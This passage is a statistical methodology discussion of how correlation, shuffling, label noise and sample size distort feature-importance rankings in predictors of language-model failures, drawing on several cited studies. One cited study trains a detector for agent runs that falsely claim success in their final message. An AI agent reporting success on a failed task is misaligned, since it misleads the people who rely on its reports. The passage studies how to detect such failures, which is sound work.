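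Near-copies of a property distort the ranking further. Suppose the table has five columns that measure length in slightly different ways, and each tree picks its first property at random from these five and steps. Five in six trees then start with a length column, and the five columns together get 53% of the credit, more than steps gets.

Permutation importance doesn't have this problem here. Both trees predict a risk of 0.1 for few steps and 0.5 for many, so shuffling the length column changes none of their predictions. But the forest can learn to ignore length only from the 20 prompts where length and steps don't match. With fewer such prompts, permutation importance also becomes unreliable.

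### Informative properties that all score low

*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) derives a formula for the opposite distortion, dilution. The formula assumes that a numerical outcome and p properties follow a joint normal distribution, in which every property has variance 1 and correlation τ₀ with the outcome, and every pair of properties has correlation c.

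The best prediction is then a weighted sum of the properties, with the same weight α for each. A property's correlation with the outcome comes partly from its own weight and partly from the weights of the p − 1 properties it is correlated with, so τ₀ = α[1 + (p − 1)c]. Shuffling a property replaces its value with an unrelated one, which raises the average squared error by 2α². Its permutation importance is therefore

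I = 2 × [τ₀/(1 − c + pc)]².

With τ₀ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Properties in the group | Permutation importance of each | Variation in the outcome that the group explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.436 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 89% |

In a group of ten correlated properties, each is as strongly correlated with the outcome as it would be alone, and the ten together explain most of the variation. But each one's score is about a thirtieth of what it would be alone, because the other nine still carry most of its information after it is shuffled. In simulations by Gregorutti and colleagues, the average scores from trained forests followed the formula closely.

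Dilution can rank the most informative properties below weaker ones. In one example, two properties each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while four independent properties each have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives the first two a score of 0.27 each and the other four a score of 0.72 each, so a researcher who kept only the top four would discard the two best predictors.

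Negative correlation has the reverse effect. For example, a benchmark might pair long documents with simple questions, when both length and question difficulty make failure more likely. Each property then partly hides the effect of the other, so a good predictor must give both large weights. If c is −0.5, two such properties each score four times as high as they would with no correlation.

The formula does not cover yes-or-no outcomes. For failure labels, it therefore indicates the direction of the distortion but not its exact size.

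### Shuffling creates impossible prompts

Shuffling a column is meant to break its link with the outcome, but it also breaks its links with the other properties. In the 200-prompt table, length and steps disagree in 20 prompts. Shuffling length raises that to about 100, so about half of the shuffled prompts have combinations that make up only a tenth of the original data.

Some of the new combinations are impossible. *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy, where shuffling creates as many pregnant men as pregnant women. In a table with columns for total prompt length and question length, shuffling creates questions longer than the prompts containing them.

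Shuffling one property can create prompts unlike any in the training data, and Hooker and Mentch explain how a forest makes predictions for them. Suppose failure depends only on the number of steps, and the training data contain no short prompts with many steps. If shuffling the lengths gives a short length to a prompt with many steps, each tree still places it in a leaf and predicts the failure rate of the training prompts there. Those may be long prompts with many steps in one tree and short prompts with few steps in another. The second tree's prediction changes only because the length changed, so length seems important even though it doesn't affect failure.

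In one demonstration, the outcome depended on only one of two properties, which had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The forest's predictions depended only on the relevant property where there were training data, but on both properties elsewhere, which raised the permutation importance of the irrelevant one.

In a larger simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten properties plus a little noise. Five properties had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all ten were independent, random forests ranked them correctly. When two of the properties with a weight of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, forests ranked both above the other three with the same weight, and often above the one with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order. In a variant, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was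 strong.

This result differs from the dilution formula, under which correlated properties score too low, because the two hold different things constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each property's correlation with the outcome, so its weight must shrink as the group grows. Hooker and Mentch fix the weights, so a perfect predictor would give the correlated pair the same scores as it would without the correlation, and the scores are too high only because the forest makes errors on unfamiliar combinations. In a real failure study, nobody knows the weights and both effects can be present, so a correlated property's score could be too high or too low, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

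The size of the error also depends on the type of predictive model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, compared ordinary shuffling with a version that avoids unrealistic cases, using Boston house-price data. In a linear regression with interactions, the share of land zoned for large lots had an importance of about 220 under ordinary shuffling and 0.72 under the restricted version. The scores from a random forest changed much less. A forest's prediction is an average of outcomes in its training data, so it can't go outside their range, whereas a regression can predict a large negative price. But the ten-property simulation shows that a forest's smaller errors can still reorder a ranking.

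SHAP values can have the same problem, because some versions also fill in unknown properties without using the known ones. Borgonovo and colleagues found that, for one house with a predicted price of about $6,000, the regression's SHAP value for the property-tax rate was equivalent to $448,000.

### Near-duplicates that seem dispensable

Drop-column importance avoids impossible prompts because the new predictor trains and predicts only on real ones. Its weakness is that correlated properties can replace one another. In the 200-prompt table, steps alone reduces the average squared error by 0.04. Deleting steps from a predictor that also has length raises the error by only 0.0144, because length provides most of the same predictive information.

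Hooker and Mentch prove that, for linear predictors, drop-column importance depends only on the part of a property that the others cannot predict. If two properties have a correlation of 0.9, each predicts 81% of the variation in the other, so each one's drop-column importance is 19% of what it would be if they were independent. At a correlation of 0.99, it falls to 2%.

The same thing can happen to a whole group of top-ranked properties. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports a test of a boosted-tree detector that used words and two-word phrases from agents' messages in simulated customer-service tasks. These are run properties, not input properties, but the statistical problem is the same. Removing the 30 properties with the highest gain and retraining lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939.

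Many of the 30 overlap, such as "successfully" and "been successfully", "processed" and "been processed", and "cancelled" and "been cancelled". The study gives their combined share of total importance as 22%, but the individual shares it lists add up to about 50%. With either figure, a large part of the importance disappeared while the predictions got barely any worse.

The remaining phrases, of which more than 1,800 had nonzero importance, could replace the 30 phrases, so this result doesn't show that the 30 were uninformative. Deleting any one of the 30 would probably change the AUROC even less, so a drop-column ranking of these phrases would be mostly noise.

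The study used the test to check whether the detector had only learned the labelling rule, which marked a failed run as a false success if the agent's last message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been". Removing these phrases gives only weak evidence that the detector had learned more, because agents often write them alongside other phrases that would reveal the same thing. A stronger test removed the entire last message, and the AUROC was still 0.924.

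The removal test also used a random split, with attempts at the same task in both the training and test sets. On tasks outside the training data, the detector's AUROC was only 0.825. Words that identify a task from the training data may therefore have compensated for some of the removed phrases.

### Overlapping measures of length

*PHRBENCH* (2026) ranks input properties, one of which contains another. The benchmark tests how language models respond when a prompt includes a false statement, such as a claim that humans cannot synthesise any vitamins. It combines 460 questions on chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming with 3,900 false statements. The researchers used boosted trees to predict when a model would both correct the false statement and answer the question correctly. This predicts success rather than failure, but the importance scores work the same way.

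The predictor used 24 properties of the prompt and had an AUROC of 0.847. Total prompt length ranked first, with 20.7% of the total SHAP importance, followed by violation of a rule of the subject (7.4%) and how localised the error was (7.2%). Question length was also one of the 24 properties, but the question is part of the prompt, so a longer question makes the whole prompt longer. A longer false statement or list of candidate answers also makes the prompt longer.

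The 20.7% is therefore not evidence that total length itself matters. The trees may have used it as a summary of several components, or as a sign of the subject if programming prompts tend to be longer. Question length could also identify individual questions, since each one appears with about eight false statements. If versions of the same question were in both the training and test sets, the predictor could match them by length and base its predictions on how models had done on the training versions.

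Properties with weak SHAP interactions can still be strongly correlated, because two properties can occur together without changing each other's effects. In the 200-prompt table, length and steps have a correlation of 0.8 but no interaction. *PHRBENCH* nevertheless concludes from weak interactions that its properties capture largely separate information. Its largest interaction, between total prompt length and question length, is 0.020, and nearly all the others are below 0.01.

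A direct test would be to retrain the predictor without total length. If the AUROC stayed near 0.847, the other properties would contain nearly all the predictive information in total length. Removing all the length properties at once would then show how much the predictor depends on length of any kind.

### Deleting correlated properties before training

The most common remedy is to delete one of each pair of closely correlated properties before training. One way to find these pairs is to apply a cut-off, such as 0.4, to Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently two properties rise together. Another way to choose which properties to delete is to calculate each one's variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the property's variation that a linear regression on all the others explains. A common cut-off is 10, which corresponds to an R² of 90%.

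These cut-offs differ greatly in strictness. For a single pair of properties, a variance inflation factor of 10 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. Length and steps in the 200-prompt table have a factor of only 2.8, so this rule keeps both and the misplaced credit remains, while the 0.4 rule removes one of them.

The stricter rule can still miss some duplicates. Suppose each prompt has ten sections whose lengths vary independently and by the same amount. Each section's length then has a correlation of about 0.32 with total length, below the cut-off, although the ten lengths together determine the total exactly. The variance inflation factor would detect this because it is calculated by regressing each property on all the others. But that regression is linear, so the factor can miss a property that is a curved function of others.

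Neither rule shows which member of a pair to keep. If researchers delete steps from the 200-prompt table, length gets all the credit. The AUROC falls from 0.738 to 0.690, a loss that is easy to overlook or accept. After pruning, each remaining property's score also reflects the properties deleted in its favour, so a published ranking should list those beside it.

Gregorutti and colleagues recommend recursive feature elimination, a slower procedure. Researchers train a forest, delete the property with the lowest permutation importance, then train a new forest and recalculate all the scores before the next deletion. In the paper's example with two strongly correlated properties and four independent ones, deleting one of the correlated pair raises the other's score from 0.27 to 0.98 and moves it to first place.

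Recalculating the importance scores after each deletion matters even when correlations are small. One simulation had 100 cases and 200 properties, only six of which were informative. When the list was reduced to two properties, the average error was 4.2% with recalculation and 23% with the original ranking used throughout. The procedure is good at finding a short list that predicts well, but its final order is a poor guide to the importance of the deleted properties, because chance may determine which of two near-duplicates is deleted first.

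### Scoring groups of properties

Grouped importance avoids having to choose between near-duplicate properties by shuffling or deleting them together. In the Gaussian example with ten properties, each scores 0.032, for a total of 0.32. Shuffling all ten together to break their link with the outcome raises the squared error by 1.78. Hooker and Mentch point out that this joint importance can't be recovered from the individual scores. They consider the most reliable check on correlated pairs to be removing or shuffling both properties together and then retraining the model.

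Removing groups of properties one at a time can greatly understate how much they contribute to prediction. In Al-Haque and Johnson's results for coding agents, removing the patch properties lowers the AUROC by 0.024, and removing the repository properties lowers it by 0.013. Removing both groups together lowers it by 0.264, about seven times the sum of the separate losses. The two groups overlapped in this way even though Al-Haque and Johnson had pruned near-duplicate properties before training.

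A group score cannot rank the properties inside the group. In the 200-prompt table, it would show that length and steps together predict failure, but not that length adds no predictive information once the number of steps is known. Only the 20 prompts that are short with many steps or long with few steps can separate the two. Researchers who write their own test prompts can add more of these, such as short logic puzzles and long documents with one simple question. Collecting more data of the usual kind would mostly add prompts that can't separate them.

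The choice of groups also affects the ranking. A group of 27 properties is more likely to contain a useful one than a group of three. A researcher who tries several groupings can also find one that favours a preferred explanation. Choosing the groups before looking at the scores prevents this.

### Shuffling among similar prompts

Strobl and colleagues' conditional permutation (2008) still scores each property separately, but it shuffles a property's values only among cases that are similar on the properties correlated with it. In the 200-prompt table, this means shuffling the values of steps separately among the short prompts and among the long ones. The squared error then rises by 0.0288, compared with 0.08 for ordinary shuffling, while length scores zero under both methods.

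Gregorutti and colleagues say that the method works well for a small number of properties but is too slow for several hundred. A table of about 50 input properties is more manageable, but if a property is correlated with ten others, few prompts will be similar on all ten, so there is little to shuffle. Grouping prompts more loosely leaves more to shuffle but brings back unrealistic combinations of values.

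Sobol-MDA, which Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet published in 2022, gets a comparable result from a single forest, without retraining. To score a property, it ignores each tree's splits on that property. A prompt that reaches such a split follows both branches, and the forest predicts its outcome from the training prompts that the remaining splits don't separate from it. The increase in error is an estimate of how much the outcome would still vary with this property if all the others were fixed. For steps in the 200-prompt table, the increase is 0.0144, the same as the drop-column importance.

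Variable importance "requires at least one more model", according to the title of a 2021 version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, written with Siyu Zhou. That extra model usually trains quickly on a table of input properties, so speed is often a minor consideration for failure predictors. The forests in *General Scales* took 4 seconds each to train, so calculating drop-column importance for 54 properties at that speed would take less than four minutes.

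Borgonovo and colleagues propose a new way to restrict the shuffling. They transform each property so that its values follow a bell curve, predict it from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. They add the shuffled errors back to the predictions and convert the results back to the original scale. The new values stay within the observed range and keep roughly the original relationships with the other properties.

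The method provably produces realistic data if the properties have a Gaussian copula, meaning they follow a joint normal distribution after the conversion. Yes-or-no properties, such as whether a prompt contains a negation, fit this assumption poorly because two values can't form a bell curve. In simulations, the method came close to the correct scores for linear regression and neural networks, but the results for random forests varied more.

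*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to raise the scores of correlated properties. For each property, the method finds the others correlated with it among cases with the same outcome. It deletes those others, trains one forest with the property and one without it, and uses the difference in accuracy as the property's importance score.

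This prevents dilution but again gives credit to properties that add nothing. In the 200-prompt table, length and steps are still strongly correlated among the failures alone and among the successes alone, so the method would score each one without the other. Measured by squared error, steps would score 0.04 and length 0.0256, although length doesn't help predict failure once the number of steps is known.

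Zhou and colleagues judge their results on medical and other public data by whether the new scores agree with expert knowledge. In heart disease data, for example, the ordinary forest gave age and gender scores near zero. They call those scores unreasonable, and their method raised both. But a risk factor can be medically important and still add little to a model that already uses its consequences, such as blood pressure and exercise test results, as inputs. Simulated data, where the correct scores are known, would be a better test.

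### Which importance is the right one?

Much of the disagreement over these remedies is about what a score should measure. Marginal importance is calculated without accounting for the relationships between properties, either by scoring a property alone or by shuffling its values across all inputs. Conditional importance measures how much a property adds to the prediction of failures once the other properties are known.

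In the ten-property simulation, a method that ranks the two correlated properties accurately by one standard is badly wrong by the other. Hooker and Mentch treat the weights as the correct answer, so the two properties should tie for third place with the other three that have a weight of 1. Borgonovo and colleagues use the same simulation but treat conditional importance as correct. By that measure, correlation reduces each of the two properties' scores from 0.1667 to 0.0332, which puts them in a tie for eighth.

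Conditional importance doesn't reward duplicates, and its restricted shuffle tests the predictor on realistic inputs. But it can give a low score to every member of an informative group. Zhou and colleagues give the example of wheat seeds, where compactness is calculated from area and perimeter. A forest that also had area and perimeter gave compactness a score near zero. They consider this wrong because compactness helps distinguish types of seed. The low score is useful, however, for deciding whether to record compactness in addition to area and perimeter.

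Choosing a version of SHAP means making the same choice. In the 200-prompt table, the average risk is 0.30. For a long prompt with many steps, learning that it is long raises the expected risk to 0.46, because most long prompts have many steps. Learning the number of steps then raises it to 0.50. In the reverse order, learning the number of steps raises the risk to 0.50, and learning the length adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives length a SHAP value of 0.08 and steps 0.12. The interventional version instead fills in an unknown number of steps without regard to length. It gives length zero and steps 0.20, because the prediction depends only on steps.

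The version of SHAP that respects the correlation between properties credits length because it averages over orders, including those in which length comes before steps and stands in for them. Conditional permutation always treats steps as known, so length gets no credit for standing in for them. Two studies could therefore both report "conditional" scores and reach different conclusions about whether length matters.

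Which score to use depends on the researcher's goal. For a quick warning before sending a prompt, length alone is useful because it is easy to count and its AUROC of 0.690 is not far below the 0.738 for steps, which someone would have to estimate. The conditional score is more useful for deciding which properties to measure in the next study, since it shows that length can be left out if steps is recorded. Neither score is enough for deciding what to change in a prompt, because both describe prediction, not the effect of an edit.

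## Would the ranking survive a new sample?

Part of the ranking would usually survive a new sample. A property keeps its place if the gap between its score and the next one is large compared with the random variation in both. In small data sets, this may be true only at the very top of the list, so a researcher who repeats the whole study with the same importance score can get a different order. Correlated properties cause a separate problem because they share credit, which makes several rankings defensible however much data there is.

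### Where the variation comes from

At least five things can change the ranking:

| What changes | How to measure its effect | Do more trees reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The forest's random seed | Retrain on the same table with other seeds | Yes |
| The sample of inputs | Retrain on different sets of inputs | No |
| The target model's random outputs | Run the target model again on the same inputs, then retrain | No |
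| Errors in the failure labels | Have a second judge label the same outputs, then retrain | No |
| The choice among equally accurate predictors | Compare the rankings from different predictors | No |

The seed determines which cases each tree trains on and which properties it can choose from at each split. Impurity importance and out-of-bag permutation importance are averages over trees, so the variance due to the seed is inversely proportional to the number of trees. Suppose that with 100 trees, the seed and the sample of inputs each give a property's score a standard deviation of 0.010, for a total of 0.014. With 10,000 trees, the seed contributes only 0.001, but the total is still 0.010. A forest that large gives almost the same ranking when rerun with a new seed, which can look like a replication even though the inputs are the same.

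Adding trees to a boosted predictor doesn't have this effect, because each new tree corrects the earlier ones and so changes the fit. Researchers can reduce the seed's influence by training several boosted predictors with different seeds and averaging them.

Liang and colleagues trained five forests of 100 trees on the same data with different seeds. For each case, they counted how many different properties appeared in at least one of the five top-10% lists. The count would be 10% of all properties if the forests agreed completely and 50% if their lists had nothing in common. On average over 12 data sets, the lists from TreeSHAP changed more between seeds than the lists from their own corrected impurity score. Global rankings should be steadier because they average over many cases.

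The target model's outputs vary because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Researchers who have several attempts per task can build one set of labels from the first attempts and another from the second, then compare the rankings that result. They could do this with the 147,002 agent runs that Srinivasan and colleagues analysed. The rankings should differ only modestly if most outcomes are consistent. In Al-Haque and Johnson's data, for example, the result varied between attempts on only 17.7% of tasks.

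### Measuring the agreement

The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of a property's score divided by its mean. A score with a mean of 0.050 and a standard deviation of 0.010 has a coefficient of 0.2. The coefficient measures the precision of one score, but the ranking also depends on how close the other scores are.

Suppose a second property has a mean of 0.045 and the same standard deviation, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The difference between the two scores has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of √(0.010² + 0.010²) = 0.014. It falls below zero in about 36% of resamples, and the two properties then swap places. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, reducing swaps to 5% of resamples would take about 22 times as many inputs.

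Rank correlation measures how closely two whole lists agree, but a change at the top of a long list barely affects it, as in the comparison of five language models. The overlap between top-*k* lists is more useful to someone who plans to act on the first few properties. It equals the number of properties on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-five lists that share three properties contain seven different ones, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Two random top-five lists drawn from 54 properties would share fewer than one property on average.

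If a researcher retrains a forest on 100 subsets of one data set and averages the scores, the standard error may be tiny. But all 100 subsets come from the same prompts, so the standard error measures only the precision of the averaging, not how much the scores would change with a new set of prompts.

### Evidence on sample size

The clearest figures on how rankings vary with sample size come from education data and do not concern AI failures. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, split each data set at random 100 times, trained a random forest on 80% of the cases each time and recorded the impurity importances. They did this for three data sets:

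| What the forest predicted | Cases | Highest score (standard deviation) | Second-highest score (standard deviation) | Coefficients of variation in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing an Open University course | 32,593 | 0.512 (0.006) | 0.137 (0.004) | 0.01–0.10 |
| Final school grade | 649 | 0.193 (0.015) | 0.068 (0.007) | 0.08–0.20 |
| University course grade | 145 | 0.131 (0.028) | 0.073 (0.030) | 0.18–0.41 |

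The top-ranked property is secure in the two larger data sets. In the data set with 145 cases, the top property is a student's previous grade average, followed by sex (0.073) and type of scholarship (0.064). If the errors were independent, sex and scholarship type would swap places in about 40% of splits. Lower ranks can be unstable even with several times as many cases. In the school data, for example, the seventh, eighth and ninth properties all score 0.036.

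These standard deviations probably understate how much a new sample would change the ranking, because any two of the training sets share about 80% of their cases. For a simple average, results from subsets containing 80% of the data vary only half as much as results from new data sets of the original size. Importance scores are not simple averages, but if the same factor applied, the chance that sex would overtake grade average in the smallest data set would rise from about 8% to 24%.

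The data sets also differ in more than sample size. The median coefficient of variation in the top ten falls from 0.23 in the smallest data set to 0.12 in the middle one, roughly as the square-root rule predicts. The largest has 50 times as many cases as the middle one, so the rule predicts a sevenfold drop, but the median falls only to 0.06. One reason is that the lower scores in the largest data set are tiny (0.005 for tenth place), so even small errors are relatively large.

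A stable ranking can still be wrong. Ma and Zhang used impurity importance, which is biased toward properties with many distinct values. This bias occurs in every sample, so a property that doesn't help predict failures can rank high in all 100 splits.

### Labels from a few generations

Even a large sample of prompts can have misleading labels if the target model answers each prompt only a few times. If a prompt produces a failure 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 5% with five answers and 78% with 150.

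*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* measured this with 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, which tests whether models produce harmful content. Two small models answered each prompt five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in the 5-answer run | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers in the 150-answer run | 7.54% | 0.63% |
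| Prompts with a failure in 5 answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 answers | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that failed only in the 150-answer run | 790 | 214 |

Sampling five answers per prompt revealed no failure on about half of the prompts that Qwen failed and three-quarters of those that Gemma failed. The label "failed at least once in five answers" would count all of these prompts as successes. If a failure predictor were trained on that label, its ranking would mostly reflect the properties of prompts the model fails often, and prompts it fails rarely may have different properties.

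The share of unsafe answers hardly changed between the runs. This suggests training on every answer separately or on each prompt's failure rate, as the study did for its own predictor. These labels are noisy when each prompt has few answers, but they don't systematically count rare failures as successes. For the same reason, Al-Haque and Johnson's success fraction seems better than their other label, which records whether a task had at least one success and so also depends on how many attempts the task received.

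The judge can also mislabel answers. In the AIRBench experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were unsafe. One of the researchers scored 200 answers without seeing its labels and agreed with it on 80%. The judge caught 76% of the failures the researcher identified, and the researcher agreed with 81% of the judge's failure labels. Nearly half of the 200 answers were failures, compared with at most 7.5% in the full runs, so the judge's error rates may be different in those runs.

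Random labelling errors make a ranking less reliable without favouring any property. In the earlier example, prompts with few reasoning steps fail 20% of the time and prompts with many steps fail 70% of the time. If a judge reverses 10% of the labels at random, the rates become 26% and 66%, and the impurity importance of steps falls from 0.12 to 0.077. Other properties' scores shrink too, so the order tends to stay the same, but the gaps between scores are smaller relative to sampling noise.

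Labelling errors do more harm when they depend on an input property. If a judge often overlooks failures in long answers, and long prompts tend to get long answers, the predictor will associate long prompts with success. Labelling new prompts with the same judge would repeat the mistake, so people need to check the labels on both long and short prompts.

### Retraining on subsets

The most direct test of a ranking is to repeat the analysis on different subsets of the inputs:

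1. Set aside whole groups, such as all the tasks from some repositories, as test cases.
2. Draw half of the remaining groups at random, without replacement.
3. Repeat every step that used the data, including the deletion of correlated properties and the tuning of the predictor.
4. Calculate the importance scores on the test cases and record the ranking.
5. Return to step 1 with a new random division, and continue for perhaps 100 rounds.

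The simple average of a half-sample varies about as much as that of a new full-size sample, so the spread needs no correction. But the predictor trains on less data, which can make weak properties harder to detect. Researchers can report how often each property reached the top five across half-samples and how often neighbouring properties swapped places, which is easier to interpret than a single list.

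Many researchers would instead use the bootstrap, which draws as many cases as the original table contains, with replacement. Copies of the same case can then end up in both the training and test sets. If 80% of the bootstrapped rows go into the training set, about 55% of the test rows have an exact copy there. The out-of-bag cases of a forest trained on the bootstrapped table have the same problem, because about 47% of a tree's out-of-bag rows have a copy among the rows it trained on.

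Bootstrapping the cases before splitting them can put copies of the same case in both the training and test sets. A deep tree can memorise the training copy and then predict the test copy correctly, which inflates the predictor's accuracy. Properties with many different values, such as length in characters, make this especially easy, so their scores are inflated too. Splitting the original cases first and bootstrapping only the training part prevents this leak.

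### Comparing scores with chance

Retraining shows how much a score varies, but a property that doesn't predict failure can still have a steady positive score. Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, compare each property's score with the scores it gets when nothing predicts the outcome. Researchers shuffle the failure labels, retrain the forest and record every property's importance. Repeating this many times gives each property its own distribution of *null importances*. Its P value is the share of all its scores, null and real, that are at least as high as the real one.

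Comparing a property's score with its null scores from shuffled data corrects for the number of values the property has, since a property whose many values give it a high score by chance also has high null scores. The more properties there are, the more shuffles this takes. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible P value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Correcting for 54 properties at the 5% level requires a P value of at most 0.05/54, or about 0.0009, and therefore at least 1,079 shuffles. Fitting a smooth curve to the null scores requires fewer shuffles, but the result then depends on the choice of curve.

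The test can also miss weak properties when impurity importance comes from fully grown trees. These trees always remove all the impurity, so the total importance is fixed. When the labels are shuffled, no strong property takes a large share, so each weak property's null score tends to be higher.

Boruta, which Kursa and Rudnicki described in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (2010), adds a shuffled copy of every property to the table and leaves the labels unchanged. It trains a forest, counts a win for each original property that scores higher than the best shuffled copy, and repeats this with new copies. A property with an even chance of winning each round would win 18 or more of 20 rounds only about once in 5,000 attempts, so Boruta would treat a property that won that often as informative. It discards properties that win too rarely and keeps testing the rest.

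The rounds all use the same prompts and labels, so 20 wins are not 20 independent confirmations. A property that happens to match the failures in one sample can win every round. Like null importances, Boruta compares properties only with chance, so two properties can both pass easily while their order remains uncertain.

### Testing the order

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the order directly. Their method applies to scores that average over many cases, such as mean absolute SHAP values and drop-column importance. If only two properties compete, with scores x₁ > x₂ and standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the P value for the order reduces to

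p = 2 × [1 − Φ((x₁ − x₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. The factor of two is needed because the researcher chose the leader after seeing the scores. For scores of 0.050 and 0.045 with standard errors of 0.010, p is 0.72. The gap would have to be about 0.028, more than five times as large, to reach the 5% level.

For a longer list, the method tests the top property against every other one. If the top property passes, the method tests the second against everything below it, and so on until a test fails. The places confirmed by then are all correct with at least the chosen probability, for example 95%. Another version checks only whether the right properties are in the top *k*, which is often enough to decide what to investigate. An earlier approach calculates confidence intervals for all ranks at once, but it confirms fewer places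 because it has to correct for every pair of properties.

The tests assume independent, unbiased scores with normally distributed errors. Scores calculated on the same prompts are often correlated, but Goldwasser and Hooker found in experiments that their tests were still valid and somewhat conservative. Adding cases until the test succeeds makes a false result more likely, because the test is repeated each time. Goldwasser and Hooker provide a sequential version for researchers who want to add cases as they go.

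A more serious limitation for failure studies is that the standard errors measure only how results vary between cases when the trained predictors are held fixed. A confirmed ranking therefore applies to those predictors on similar prompts, and retraining on new prompts could still change it.

Confidence intervals for drop-column importance have the same limitation. Cheng and Zheng (2026) describe the basic method in *LOCO-AdaMP*. It compares the errors of two predictors, one with the property and one without, on each held-out case. In the example with one split on reasoning steps, the predictors differ on 40 of 100 held-out prompts. The one that uses steps is right on 28 of these and the other on 12. The difference in accuracy is 0.16, with a standard error of 0.061, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.28. Steps help, but a second property with a drop-column importance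 of 0.10 could easily be just as useful.

Held-out cases can't be used for training, which is a problem when failures are scarce. Cheng and Zheng avoid this by combining many small models, each trained on a random subset of both cases and properties. For any case and property, some of the models used neither, and averaging their predictions gives the required comparison without retraining. When few properties matter, many subsets contain none of them, so the method gradually samples promising properties more often. In simulations with 200 cases, this made the predictions considerably more accurate. The theory covers numerical outcomes, so it would suit a task's success rate better than a yes-or-no label.

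### Averaging predictors before scoring them

Researchers who have trained several predictors can average the predictors' importance scores, or average the predictions and compute importance scores once for the combined predictor. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) show in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that averaging the predictions usually gives more accurate drop-column scores.

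The two predictors compared in a drop-column score both make avoidable errors because their training data are limited, and these errors generally don't cancel. Averaging the scores of many predictors reduces random variation, but the result still includes the avoidable error of a typical predictor. Averaging the predictions before computing the score reduces that error. For squared error and B predictors whose outputs have a correlation of ρ, averaging the predictions multiplies the systematic error in the score by ρ + (1 − ρ)/B. With ten predictors and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55.

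Paillard and colleagues tested this on three simulated problems with 20 properties and known importances. Combining the predictions made drop-column scores more accurate and their rankings more consistent between subsets of the data. It did the same for SAGE, which uses Shapley's rule to divide a predictor's accuracy among the properties. Permutation importance barely improved, because it compares two errors from the same predictor, so much of the avoidable error cancels.

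In the forest experiments, the individual predictors were single trees. For a failure study, this means calculating drop-column importance from the whole forest's predictions. The usual out-of-bag permutation score, which averages over trees, is probably only slightly worse.

They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people. Ten boosted-tree models explained 54% of the variation on average and 62% when combined. Two proteins with known links to insulin stood out in the combined model's drop-column scores, but when the ten models' separate scores were averaged, the error bars largely overlapped zero. The models had learning rates from 0.01 to 1, so some were probably poor, which left more error for averaging to correct. Combining ten well-tuned failure predictors might help less.

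### Equally accurate predictors can rank properties differently

Combining predictors into one ranking hides how much they disagree. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting the disagreement as a range called *model class reliance*. The range runs from the lowest to the highest permutation importance a property has among all predictors of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best predictor's.

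For the 200 prompts from the discussion of correlation, a predictor that uses only the number of steps has an average squared error of 0.170, and one that uses only length has an error of 0.184. With a tolerance of 0.015, both are acceptable. The importance of steps then ranges from 0 to at least 0.08, and that of length from 0 to at least 0.05, so neither property is indispensable. With a tolerance of 0.010, every acceptable predictor must use steps, so the range for steps no longer includes zero.

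The result depends on the tolerance, which researchers must justify, and the extremes are hard to find for complex predictors. Paillard and colleagues note that researchers have estimated how importance varies over entire classes of models only when the models are simple. A forest study can at least compare a few good alternatives. Al-Haque and Johnson's forest and boosted trees had the same AUROC, but their SHAP analysis used only the boosted trees. Ranking the properties with the forest too would be a quick check.

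Such a check can matter because models that predict about equally well can rank properties differently. In Ma and Zhang's school data, a linear model explained just under a quarter of the variation in grades and a forest just over a quarter, but the two models' rankings of the linear model's top ten properties had an average correlation of only 0.52. The properties supplied to a model can also differ without much effect on its predictions. In the AIRBench experiment, boosted trees found hidden failures in Qwen at 2.48 times the random rate using 35 measures of wording, and at 2.44 times using 1,024 numbers that represent meaning. Two studies that each used one of these sets of properties could predict about equally well and have no property in common.

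### What failure studies report

Studies of AI failures have compared rankings across labels and target models, and accuracy across data sets:

| Study | Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Haque and Johnson | Rankings under different definitions of success | Stability to the choice of label |
| Srivatsa and Kochmar | Ranks across classifiers and target models | Stability to the predictor and target model |
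| Motger and colleagues | Rankings across five target models | Stability to the target model |
| *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* | AUROC on unseen tasks and benchmarks | Stability of accuracy |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | AUROC after removing the top 30 phrases | Stability of accuracy |
| *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* | Hidden failures found, over 2,000 resamples of fixed predictions | Precision of one predictor's results |

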